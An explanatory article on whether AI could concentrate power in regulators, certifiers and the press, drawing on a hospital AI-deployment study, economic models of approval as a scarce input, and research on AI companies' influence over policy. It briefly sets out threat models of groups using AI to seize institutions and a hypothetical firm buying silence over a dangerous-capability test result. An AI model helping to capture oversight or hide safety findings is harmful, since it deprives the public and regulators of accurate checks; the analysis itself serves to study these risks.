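# AI and the concentration of power in regulators, certifiers and the media

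## What certifying institutions do and why control of them is power

Certifying institutions judge whether things are safe, lawful or true. They include regulators, auditors, courts and news outlets. Hardly anyone can test a medicine at home or check a report from a distant war, so people rely on these judgements, which gives power to whoever controls the institutions. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make this power matter more. If software, goods and text become cheap to produce, a small group that controls approval could keep its influence while producing very little itself.

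### The approvals behind one hospital product

HealthVCF, a program from the company Nanox AI, searches CT scans for collapsed vertebrae. It flags any vertebra that has lost more than a quarter of its height, and a clinician then confirms or rejects the finding. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when five hospitals in Britain's National Health Service tried to install it.

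The program already had a CE mark, the sign that a product meets European Union requirements. The maker of a device in this risk class cannot award the mark alone. It needs a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state authorises to check products before sale. Even with the mark, the program needed approval from data-protection staff at each hospital, which took 5 to 13 months. The four hospitals that finished needed another 7 to 13 months to analyse a first scan, which they did 17 to 20 months after the project started in April 2022.

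Some of the researchers work for Nanox AI, and the team reconstructed the timings afterwards from emails and meeting records. The overall pattern therefore deserves more weight than the exact number of months. The amount of paperwork does not seem to explain the delays. The hospital that asked for nine documents signed off in five months. Another asked for three but took thirteen months, raised concerns about indemnity and procurement that no other site had, and then withdrew. Each hospital had a single contact for these approvals, often with no cover for holidays or sickness.

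In the United States a similar product meets a different set of gatekeepers, several of them private.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise an AI-enabled medical device before its maker can sell it. The agency's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers products that have passed a "focused review" of safety and effectiveness. The public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so a hospital that relies on the FDA cannot repeat its review. The list grew past 1,300 products in December 2025, and 1,039 of them were for imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

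The International Organization for Standardization, a non-governmental body, publishes ISO 13485, a standard for how medical device makers manage quality. On 2 February 2026 the FDA wrote it into its manufacturing rules, as the agency explains in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*.

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI in June 2026. It covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training rather than individual AI products, as the law firm Hooper Lundy pointed out in *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). The New Jersey network Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate.

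**Insurer.** Hospitals want to know who will pay for an AI tool. American insurers pay by billing code, and the American Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, maintains the main set of codes. New technology often starts with a provisional code, which does not guarantee payment, and promotion to a permanent one is slow and uneven (*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* gives the example of software that detects heart failure). Medicare, the public insurer for older people, also issues codes. Qure.ai needed codes from both bodies for two chest-scan products that the FDA cleared in November 2026. Its press release, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), lists American Medical Association codes for lung nodules and a Medicare code for calcium in the heart's arteries. Malpractice insurers matter too. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, one such insurer, told Medical Economics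 (2025) that some carriers were adding special AI cover, which may treat FDA-approved tools differently from experimental ones.

Courts rule after something has gone wrong, but hospitals plan around how they might rule. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that American malpractice law generally leaves liability with the physician even when AI was involved. Jurors' views may also change how doctors work. According to AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026), Michael Bernstein of the Warren Alpert Medical School found that a jury may be more sympathetic to a radiologist who read the scan twice rather than once.

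**Press.** The press is the weakest of the six gates for a medical device, because hospitals don't need a newspaper's permission to use one. But buyers and patients have to hear about a product somewhere. Trade outlets report the regulator's decisions, as in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). They also carry companies' own announcements. In the headline of one release, Qure.ai called its platform the industry's most comprehensive for chest care.

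### Three judgements and two kinds of force

These bodies differ in what they judge and in why people comply. Some are backed by law, and anyone who ignores their decisions risks a fine, seizure of goods or prison, while others rely only on public trust.

| Body | What it judges | Why others comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Is the product safe? | Law |
| Standards body | Does the maker work in a safe way? | Trust, or law once a regulator adopts the standard |
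| Hospital data-protection office | Is this use of patient data lawful? | Law |
| Auditor | Does the hospital use AI safely and lawfully? | Trust |
| Court | Did someone break a legal duty? | Law |
| Press | Is the claim true? | Trust |

Insurers do not fit the table because their decisions are about money. Even so, Medicare's refusal to pay for a product can make it fail as surely as the FDA's refusal to approve it.

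Institutions also rely on one another's judgement. A malpractice insurer that charges more for tools without FDA approval is relying on the FDA, which in turn relies on a standards body. Whoever steers an institution early in this chain therefore influences decisions well outside its legal remit.

Any one of several offices could have stopped HealthVCF at a given hospital, but none of them could have installed it alone. A group can therefore keep a rival's product out by controlling one office, but it needs control of nearly all of them to get its own product adopted.

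### Capture, rent, power and legitimacy

*Capture* is the steering of a certifying institution towards the interests of those it exists to judge. It can happen without corruption, as when an inspector who learns everything about a product from its maker comes to see it as the maker does. *Media capture* is control of news coverage by a government or private interest through ownership, money or threats.

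*Rent* is income above what it takes to keep a service supplied, and it usually arises because something stops others from supplying that service. Suppose a company needs £40 a scan to keep a scan-reading service running. If it charges £100 because no rival has approval, £60 is rent, and the company has a reason to spend part of that on keeping rivals unapproved.

*Formal power* is authority that the law gives. *Actual power* is the ability to get one's way through money, force or organisation. In the British hospitals, actual power sometimes exceeded formal power and sometimes fell short of it. The data-protection offices had a formal remit over patient data, but Vijjhalwar and colleagues found some of them also ruling on funding, clinical risk and the boundary with research, because the file had to pass through their office. At another hospital, the data-protection assessment went through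 without addressing whether the intended use of the data was lawful, which is one of the questions such an assessment is meant to answer.

*Legitimacy* is the belief of those affected that an institution has the right to decide. The idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* was published after his death in 1920. Weber thought that people obey partly out of habit, self-interest and fear, but that these are too unreliable to sustain a system of rule by themselves, so rulers also try to cultivate a belief that their rule is rightful. He described three grounds for that belief: long tradition, the exceptional personal qualities of a leader, and rules that people accept as properly made. Modern regulators and courts rest mainly on the third. People obey whoever holds the office, so long as that person gained it under the rules. Weber also thought that bureaucracies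 rule through knowledge, a description that fits institutions whose only product is expert judgement.

Legitimacy in Weber's sense depends on what people believe about an institution, and they can be wrong. A regulator can stay legitimate after being captured, as long as nobody notices, or lose its legitimacy to a rumour even though it is honest. This makes an existing institution worth capturing even when a powerful group could found a new one, because the group inherits trust that took decades to build. That trust is also fragile, which matters most for auditors and news outlets because they have no legal power to compel people once it is lost.

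### The worry as four claims

The case for concern runs through four claims, and any of them can fail.

1. **AI makes production cheap.** This fails if the main costs lie in things AI does not cheapen, such as chips, energy or clinical trials. It also matters who gains from the cheapness. If a few companies own all the production, they may be powerful enough without any help from certifiers.
2. **Approval stays necessary.** It would stop being necessary if *bypass* became easy, meaning that sellers or speakers could reach users, markets or audiences without the institution that controls the usual route. Checking might also become as cheap as making.
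3. **Few people control approval.** The hospital evidence cuts both ways here. A single contact handled data-protection approval at each site. But the full set of gatekeepers is long, and they have no common owner.
4. **Those people use approval to keep control.** The name for this is *entrenchment*, the use of present control to make its own removal harder. Delay alone is poor evidence of it. Nothing in the British study suggests that staff at the hospital that withdrew were protecting a position of their own, and cautious officials cause delays just as captured ones do.

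The full worry is justified only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance. A partial version could still do harm. For example, a captured regulator is bad for patients even if the capture lasts only five years.

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three ways AI could lead to extreme concentration of power. Groups could use AI to seize control of existing institutions, economic forces could make some actors rich enough to influence or bypass those institutions, and interference with what people can know could stop them from noticing and organising. Taking over a regulator or a court is an example of the first, buying influence over one is an example of the second, and media capture is an example of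 the third. Hadshar told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she was most worried about combinations of the three, and that she expected messier and more gradual processes than military coups to matter a lot. She focuses mainly on production, because whoever commands huge AI workforces no longer needs other people's labour or consent. Control of certifiers could concentrate power even if production were spread widely, because that power comes from the authority to refuse approval.

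### Three possible controllers

AI companies, including the frontier developers that train the most capable general models, are the newest candidates for control of certifying institutions. Such a company has an interest in how certifiers judge its products, and it may also sell the certifiers their tools. 80,000 Hours illustrate this with an invented company, Apex AI, which holds three of the nine seats on an American oversight council and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advice. Apex has far more power than its third of the votes gives it, because its systems come to draft most of the proposals and control what the other members see. The story assumes AI well beyond today's, but people who cannot check an analysis already depend on whoever supplies it.

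Governments already hold formal power over regulators and, to varying degrees, over courts. They can grant a permit to reward a friend or open an investigation to punish a critic. Measures that restrain one controller of these institutions can strengthen another. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

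Some elites, such as licensed professions and media owners, held their position before AI. The American Medical Association's billing codes give doctors a say over which software gets paid for. Malpractice law burdens doctors, but it probably also protects their place, since a hospital that dropped the radiologist would have to find someone else to carry the liability. Governments sometimes intervene in such arrangements. In July 2026 Medicare proposed several codes of its own to replace the association's, and the American Urological Association, in its *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*, took this as a sign that the agency might move away from the doctors' process. Medicare also proposed an interim policy that month for paying for diagnostic software, which the law firm Reed Smith described in *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical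 service*.

80,000 Hours expects people who hold power today, including voters, civil society and the media, to resist newcomers who threaten it. That resistance is a real check on AI companies. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a profession is resisting a newcomer to serve the public or to protect its own rents, because it may behave in much the same way in both cases.

### What would count as lasting

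Control is lasting if the same group, or successors it chooses, still decides after changes of government, technology and ownership. 80,000 Hours consider a much longer span, in which AI systems preserve a dead ruler's values permanently. Surviving the three changes is a less demanding standard, and it can be tested against historical cases.

The test applies to the group that steers an institution, since the institution can easily outlive that group. The FDA has served presidents of both parties. It has also kept its control over approval through a change in technology. The chest X-ray reader it cleared in September 2026 uses a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Neither fact shows whether the same interests have guided the agency throughout. A group passes the test for a change of government if it keeps its say after its political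 opponents take office. It passes for a change in technology, such as audiences moving from newspapers to AI assistants, if it controlled the old approval and also controls the new one. Ownership separates the candidates most sharply. A family that sells its newspapers loses its say over what they print, but a licensed profession can't lose its say this way because it has no shares to sell.

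## Why approval could stay scarce when production becomes cheap

The bottleneck argument is that when one ingredient of a product becomes abundant, buyers pay little for it and their money goes to whatever is still scarce. This holds only when the ingredients can't easily replace one another, just as cheap flour can't replace a baker's oven. The argument implies that AI could make certifiers' approval more valuable by making everything else cheap, provided that AI can't also supply the approval.

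Growth economists disagree about how much bottlenecks limit growth. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which AI can take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas, but doing more of one task is a poor substitute for another that is in short supply. The tasks that improve slowest then hold back growth. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that growth could still explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. This dispute is about the size of the economy, and a certifier could take a large share of the income in either case.

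### A service that needs a signature

Suppose a service costs $1,000, of which $900 pays for production and $100 for a sign-off that the law requires. The $100 just covers the cost of supplying the sign-off, so the certifier earns no rent. AI then cuts the cost of production to $20. The sign-off's share of the total cost rises from 10% to 83%, although the fee has not changed.

That jump doesn't by itself earn certifiers more. If many of them compete, each still gets $100 and customers pay $120. But if there is only one certifier, customers are still willing to pay $1,000, and producers compete until they sell at cost, the certifier can charge up to $980, of which $880 is rent. Before AI, the same monopolist could have charged only $100, because production cost the other $900. The certifier can therefore capture the whole saving in production.

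If AI also cuts the cost of checking to $5, competition pushes the fee down to $5 when anyone may sign, but the fee can stay at $980 when the law lets only one body sign.

| Situation | Production cost | Checking cost | Sign-off fee | Customer pays | Certifier's rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | $900 | $100 | $100 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Cheap production, competing certifiers | $20 | $100 | $100 | $120 | $0 |
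| Cheap production, sole certifier | $20 | $100 | up to $980 | up to $1,000 | up to $880 |
| Cheap checking too, anyone may sign | $20 | $5 | $5 | $25 | $0 |
| Cheap checking too, sole certifier by law | $20 | $5 | up to $980 | up to $1,000 | up to $975 |

A real monopolist would probably charge less than $980, since some customers would go without at that price. If a law limits who may sign but admits half a million competing licence-holders, the fee should still fall close to $5, unless they agree on prices or the law fixes how long each check must take.

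The $5 also excludes liability. If one sign-off in a thousand leads to a $50,000 claim against the signer, the average cost rises by $50. The fee would then be about $55 even under open competition, because the extra $50 is a real cost rather than rent.

### Why checking might stay expensive

The example simply assumed that checking becomes cheap. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that for much important work it won't. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) For each task, which they label i, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person check the result. The cost to automate is:

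c_A(i) = H(i) / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H(i) is the amount of information the task involves, roughly how many things someone would have to measure to get it right. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is knowledge that a firm keeps to itself, such as records of past cases. Computing power and knowledge keep growing, so this cost keeps falling. The cost to verify is:

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) × t_fb(i) / S_nm

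S_nm is the checker's stock of experience, and w(S_nm) is the wage paid for that experience. The feedback time, t_fb(i), is how long a mistake takes to show. It is milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting time as a cost because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known.

Experience reduces the work of checking, since an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But experts' pay may rise faster than their efficiency. If pay grows with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much. If that person checks four times as fast, each check costs twice as much.

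Two shares follow from these costs. The share of tasks that AI does for less than the going wage w is m_A. The share that people can afford to check is m_H, where "afford" means that c_H(i) is below B, the most anyone will pay to check that task. The difference is what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap:

Δm = m_A − m_H

Catalini and colleagues also define the verifiable share, s_v, as the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people and that people can afford to check. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, AI is cheaper on eight, people can afford to check five, and four meet both conditions. The verifiable share is 0.4, and the gap between the share AI does more cheaply and the share people can afford to check is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The worrying tasks are the four that AI does cheaply but nobody can afford to check, a share of 0.4. The gap understates this share because one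 of the five checkable tasks is still too expensive to automate. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the gap only as a rough gauge.

Their reason for calling verification a production technology comes from how they count useful work:

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

The economy's capacity for measurable work comes from human time and the work of AI agents, but only the verified part of the agents' work counts. With 100 units of AI work and a verifiable share of 0.4, the economy gets 40 useful units from AI. Doubling either the AI work or the verifiable share brings that to 80. Better checking therefore raises output just as more computers do, though firms usually treat it as a compliance cost.

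The rest of the agents' work can do harm, which the model counts as a loss:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

Here τ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people intended. With τ at 0.9, the 60 unchecked units produce a loss of 6.

Catalini and colleagues also expect good checkers to become rarer. People learn to check work by doing it, and firms are automating the junior jobs where people used to learn. Checking itself works against this scarcity, because experts who check AI's work leave behind corrections and records that developers can use to automate the experts' field.

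The paper is theoretical and does not measure either cost across the economy. Human verification is also scarce partly by definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check as ordinary production once a machine can do it. Computers can already check formal mathematical proofs, for example. How much checking will still require humans is an empirical question. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since the two may share blind spots, but they assume the size of this effect rather than estimate it. Using differently built models as checkers, as they suggest, would reduce it.

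In the model, certifiers' income depends most on B. When nobody has to pay for failures, firms have little reason to pay for checking, so they release unchecked work. However scarce their skill, certifiers therefore gain only where law, liability or wary customers create demand for it. Where that demand exists, Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to gather in a few "underwriters of record", firms rich enough to cover the losses from failures. They also expect regulation to protect firms that have already won approval, because newcomers can't quickly copy a compliance record.

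### If computing power can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. It calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either ever more of it or an ever higher price for it. Energy and logistics are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed.

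Restrepo shows that AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Suppose that people kept one bottleneck task to themselves. The rest of the economy would expand around it, and an extra unit of that task would become more and more valuable. Sooner or later it would be worth spending computing power on, however inefficiently. After that, output follows computing power:

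Y = A × (Q + C) + N

Y is output, Q is computing power, and A, which does not stand for public knowledge here, is output per unit of computing power. C is the labour of people who compete with AI, measured by the computing power needed to replace them. N is the limited contribution of people in supplementary work that AI does not do. Only Q keeps growing. People still earn wages, but never more than the cost of replacing them with computers, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

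The law can keep the sign-off fee above $5, the price of having a computer do the check. The reasoning that caps the fee at $5 relies on Restrepo's first premise, that replacing any kind of human work takes a finite amount of computing power. If only a licensed person may sign, no amount of computing power produces a valid signature, so the amount needed is in effect infinite. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through a similar case for physical work. If machines can never do at least one essential physical task, human labour is still needed even with unlimited computing power. A task that the law reserves for people has the same effect in the model, except that a legislature can vote to lift the restriction.

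Restrepo lists judicial work among the possible supplementary tasks. That seems plausible for a court that settles a steady number of disputes, which could still be staffed by humans as the economy grew. The label fits less well where the law requires approval for every new product. The law then creates a bottleneck, because companies can't sell more new products without more approvals.

Restrepo also responds to the objection that medicine needs a human touch, asking whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor for lack of it. This is a good answer to the claim that patients will insist on human doctors, but it doesn't address legal restrictions, because parents can't choose a doctor that the law forbids.

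Catalini and colleagues reply that output nobody has verified may not be worth having, so an economy that grows with computing power alone could be hollow. The disagreement is about whether computers can also do the checking. If they can, there is no longer a technical reason for approval to stay scarce, only a legal one.

### Which owners gain

Rudolf Laine, who wrote the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) with Luke Drago, thinks the owners of capital gain most from AI. Laine uses "capital" for both physical assets, such as factories and data centres, and the money that buys them. Money now buys talent only with difficulty, because rich people struggle to judge who is good, and the best people are few and often care about things other than pay. If an AI were an excellent researcher, a company could run as many copies of it as it could afford chips for. Whoever held capital when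 AI replaced labour might then stay ahead permanently, because newcomers could no longer win through talent.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) agree that the fraction of income that comes from investments rather than wages may rise greatly, and they compare ways to spread it, such as giving every citizen shares in companies. But company shares would not spread the certifier's $880 if the right to sign comes with a public office or a professional licence.

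One reply to Laine was that "capital" is too broad a category to be useful. An ice-cream van and a rare-earth refinery are both capital, but only the refinery's owner is likely to become powerful. On this view, once anyone can buy AI labour, inequality will depend on who holds specific bottlenecks such as chip factories, electricity and rare earths, and today's powerful groups will split according to which of these they hold. Laine answered that chip factories and power stations are capital, which is true but does not identify which capital will matter. The right to certify could also be a bottleneck, although it is not capital in Laine's sense because often nobody can buy it.

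The two views are compatible where approval means accepting liability. The underwriters Catalini describes need a lot of money to cover claims, so the owners of capital may become the certifiers in those markets.

### Law and medicine now

Licensed professionals already hold the legal right to sign off on work. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes three bottlenecks between better AI and affordable legal help in the United States. The first is regulation. Rules against the unauthorised practice of law restrict who may give legal advice, and other rules restrict what kinds of organisation may sell it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), summarising the essay, lists the other two as adversarial dynamics and the errors of human oversight.

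If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, each has twice as many to answer. The critic who found "capital" too broad was more hopeful, suggesting that AI could let an ordinary person match a rich opponent's legal team and no longer be overwhelmed by paperwork. Both points could be right, in which case lawsuits would become fairer without becoming cheaper. A will has no opponent, so cheap drafting is more likely to lower the bill.

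A law licence gives its holder far less market power than the monopoly in the $1,000 example, because the United States has more than a million lawyers. A client who drafts a contract with a chatbot and wants a lawyer only to check it can shop around, which should push the fee towards the cost of checking. The rules on who can own a law firm may matter more than the licence. Most states do not let non-lawyers own law firms, so an AI company can't buy a firm, have its lawyers sign the AI's work in bulk and undercut everyone else.

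In medicine, Catalini and colleagues expect hospitals to pay doctors more for checking what AI produces and taking responsibility for it than for doing the work themselves. American malpractice law already supports that expectation.

Some states have also reserved particular tasks for people. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for care, but only a licensed clinician may deny a request as medically unnecessary. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, though therapists may still use it for supporting tasks such as paperwork. Utah moved in the other direction in January 2026 with a pilot that lets AI from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor signing each one.

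These rules are too few to show a trend, and they differ in how much they benefit the profession. California reserves only refusals for licence-holders, because that is where a mistake harms the patient and the insurer saves money. That looks much more like protection for patients than a way to make work for doctors. The Illinois rule covers a whole service, so it keeps more business with licence-holders, whatever its purpose.

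### When approval is the scarce input

The most that a sole certifier can charge is what customers will pay minus the cost of everything else, so its maximum fee falls when other inputs are scarce. If a shortage of chips or electricity means that AI lowers the cost of production only to $850, the certifier can charge at most $150 rather than $980. If the service needs a room in an expensive city and rent adds $700 to the $20 production cost, the landlord gets most of the gain and the certifier can charge at most $280. If a single company controls the AI, neither it nor the certifier can sell anything without the other, so they have to bargain over the $880.

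Approval is the scarce input only where computing power and land are fairly cheap for the service in question, buyers cannot skip the check, and the approvers are few or avoid competing on price. The first condition fits software, advice and diagnosis better than housing or steel. The difficulty of checking matters less than it first appears. Hard checks can make approval scarce even without a restrictive law, but when checks are easy, whether approval is scarce depends on the law.

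Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, but AI can't add licences unless the authorities agree to issue them. This legal restriction helps the certifier, and it can also hurt people who avoid AI altogether. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI, because they could always set up a zone without it and produce as before, but he accepts that this fails if they need some other finite resource. Approval can be such a resource. For example, a producer who still spends $900 on human labour would lose money by paying a $980 fee and selling the service for $1,000.

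In the long run, the cost of changing the law or getting round it limits the fee. A sole certifier that collects $880 in rent on each of a million services a year has $880 million a year to defend. Its customers would together gain at least that much if others were allowed to sign, but a customer who buys one service a year would gain only about $880.

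## How companies come to steer their regulators

A certifier that collects $880 million a year in rent has far more reason to fight over the rules than a customer who would save $880. The economist George Stigler built a general theory of regulation on this imbalance in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). When a rule raises an industry's profits, a few firms gain a lot each, so they have reason to hire lobbyists, follow the drafting and support friendly politicians. Millions of customers bear the cost, but each loses too little to bother finding out why. Small groups are also easier to organise, as Mancur Olson had argued in 1965, because in a large group each member can leave the work to the rest.

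Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). He tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where the railways mostly hauled freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

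Farmers and railways were both organised groups with plenty at stake. The theory implies that organised groups tend to beat the general public, not that one particular industry always wins. It doesn't explain how an agency ends up serving a company when it has a public mandate and most of its staff believe in that mandate.

### The price of silence

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) use a model of hidden information to explain how companies come to steer their regulators. In simplified form, a legislature lets a monopoly supplier charge enough to cover its costs, which are either $100 million or $70 million a year. The legislature can't tell which, so it allows $100 million to make sure the service continues. A supplier whose costs are $70 million then keeps the extra $30 million a year as rent.

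The legislature also employs an agency, which sometimes finds proof that costs are low. If the agency discloses the proof, the supplier loses its $30 million, so the supplier would pay up to that much for silence. Paying officials is inefficient, however. A suitcase of cash is illegal, and a well-paid job in five years' time may cost the company more than it is worth to the official. The legislature prevents capture only if

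s ≥ k × R

where s is the official's reward for disclosing, R is the rent that disclosure would destroy, and k is the fraction of each dollar the company spends that reaches the official as a benefit. If k is one half, the reward must be worth at least $15 million. The public would still come out $15 million ahead by paying it.

| Arrangement | Rent at stake (R) | Fraction reaching the official (k) | Reward needed (s) |
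| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $30 million | 0.5 | $15 million |
| Strict limits on gifts and later jobs | $30 million | 0.1 | $3 million |
| Supplier may keep only a third of any saving | $10 million | 0.5 | $5 million |

Limits on gifts and later jobs lower k. The legislature can also lower R by letting the supplier keep less of what it saves, but the supplier then has less reason to cut its costs. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture leads governments to choose regulation that gives firms weaker incentives to be efficient. Preventing capture in this way therefore causes some waste.

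The hidden fact could also be a safety result. Suppose a test shows that a new AI model would help people build weapons, and disclosing this would delay a launch at a cost of $200 million. The company could spend up to that much to keep the result hidden, and even if only 1% of it reached the official, silence could be worth $2 million to them. Governments rarely pay bonuses for bad news, so officials who disclose it are rewarded mostly with professional pride, reputation and safety from punishment. That is enough for many people, though the economic model doesn't account for this because it assumes everyone is self-interested. But the amount a company would pay for silence rises with the value of its products, while a civil servant's salary does not. A second tester who would find the same result independently helps a great deal, because the company would have to pay both to stay silent.

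The model assumes that the agency already has the damaging evidence. In practice, a company may have easier options, such as keeping the agency from getting the evidence or from thinking to ask for it.

### What passes through each channel

Sometimes companies influence regulators as directly as in the model, by giving them money or gifts. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded, killing eleven workers. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that a federal investigation then found that officials at the Minerals Management Service had taken meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from oil companies. The government abolished the agency and split its work among three new ones.

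Most influence on AI policy is subtler. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interview sessions with experts on American AI policy, held in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. The counts of their answers therefore reflect what informed outsiders worried about, with some prompting, before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

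A regulator that can't examine a model itself has to rely on what the developer chooses to reveal, which gives the company control over the facts the regulator sees. In nine of the 17 interviews, experts described companies managing information this way, for example when OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. The US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, got early access to new models through a voluntary arrangement the Biden administration had negotiated with the companies, according to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk by a former staff member. A tester may hesitate to embarrass a company that can withdraw its access. Without the arrangement, though, the government might not have seen the models before release.

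Companies that hire former officials gain their contacts and inside knowledge. The hope of a future job can also influence officials long before they leave, and it is the most realistic form of the bribe that Laffont and Tirole describe. Two of Wei's interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French digital minister who took a stake in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. Another recalled that a top aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had joined Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Experts disagreed about how much these moves into industry mattered in 2024, but some expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

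People also move from industry into government, and outside funders can pay for government posts. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were somewhat less likely to back the most extreme regulation. The experts may have brought an industry outlook with them, or the most extreme proposals may have been badly designed.

Research funding mainly influences which questions academics study. A company can find academics who already agree with it and give them a laboratory, an advisory post or computing time, so it doesn't have to pay others to change their minds. Each result may be honest even as the field drifts towards topics that suit the sponsor. Universities depend on companies partly because they can't afford the computers that research on the largest models requires. Ten interviews included concerns about academia.

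Agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews, determines which options legislators see as available. Companies argue that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or they publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for legislation. One interviewee compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Such policies can also do good, as Wei and colleagues point out, since a company that has thought hard about safety may have the best draft.

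A shared outlook affects whose views officials take seriously. Experts in seven interviews worried about the influence of status, including politicians' wish to be close to a famous chief executive and the idea that only people who build AI understand its risks. None of them thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars say financial regulators did with finance.

### How much the AI evidence can show

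Most of the experts interviewed did not think that AI companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a claim of capture needs evidence of both. The public interest is hard to establish, since the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation and preventing harm was the only one that most of them shared. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, rather than the barriers to competitors that Stigler had in mind. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of these thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars.

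In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to map the tactics more systematically. A group of seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to "ethics washing". The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection put together by experts. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around AI summits and AI Act negotiations, which they sampled after filtering 24,629 search results by source, keywords and relevance. Two people coded each article independently, then settled their differences by discussion.

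Researchers counted 249 instances of regulatory capture mechanisms, and only 11 of the articles they reviewed had none. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common category, followed by evasion of existing law. Nearly half the articles contained a justification for industry's position, most often the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

The list of mechanisms is more useful for knowing where to look for capture than for judging how serious it is. Those totals are also poor evidence of how often capture happens, which Birhane and colleagues state they did not set out to measure. Many of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or complaining in public about unfair rules, could occur without changing any policy. The coding was also difficult. Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of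 articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. People who collect stories about capture naturally find more lobbying, while a news agency may report a summit without covering the meetings beforehand.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. The researchers collected 13,698 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and some others. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Checked against human labels, the model found about 90% of the sentences containing citations, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out were correct.

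Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. At equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses also didn't stand out for citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for more than half of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

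This is good evidence against the flooding theory, at least for public comments. It also fits Wei's interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But it does not address the problem in Laffont and Tirole's model, where the company gains by keeping evidence out of the record. We would expect a short comment with four citations both from a company with nothing to add and from one with something to hide.

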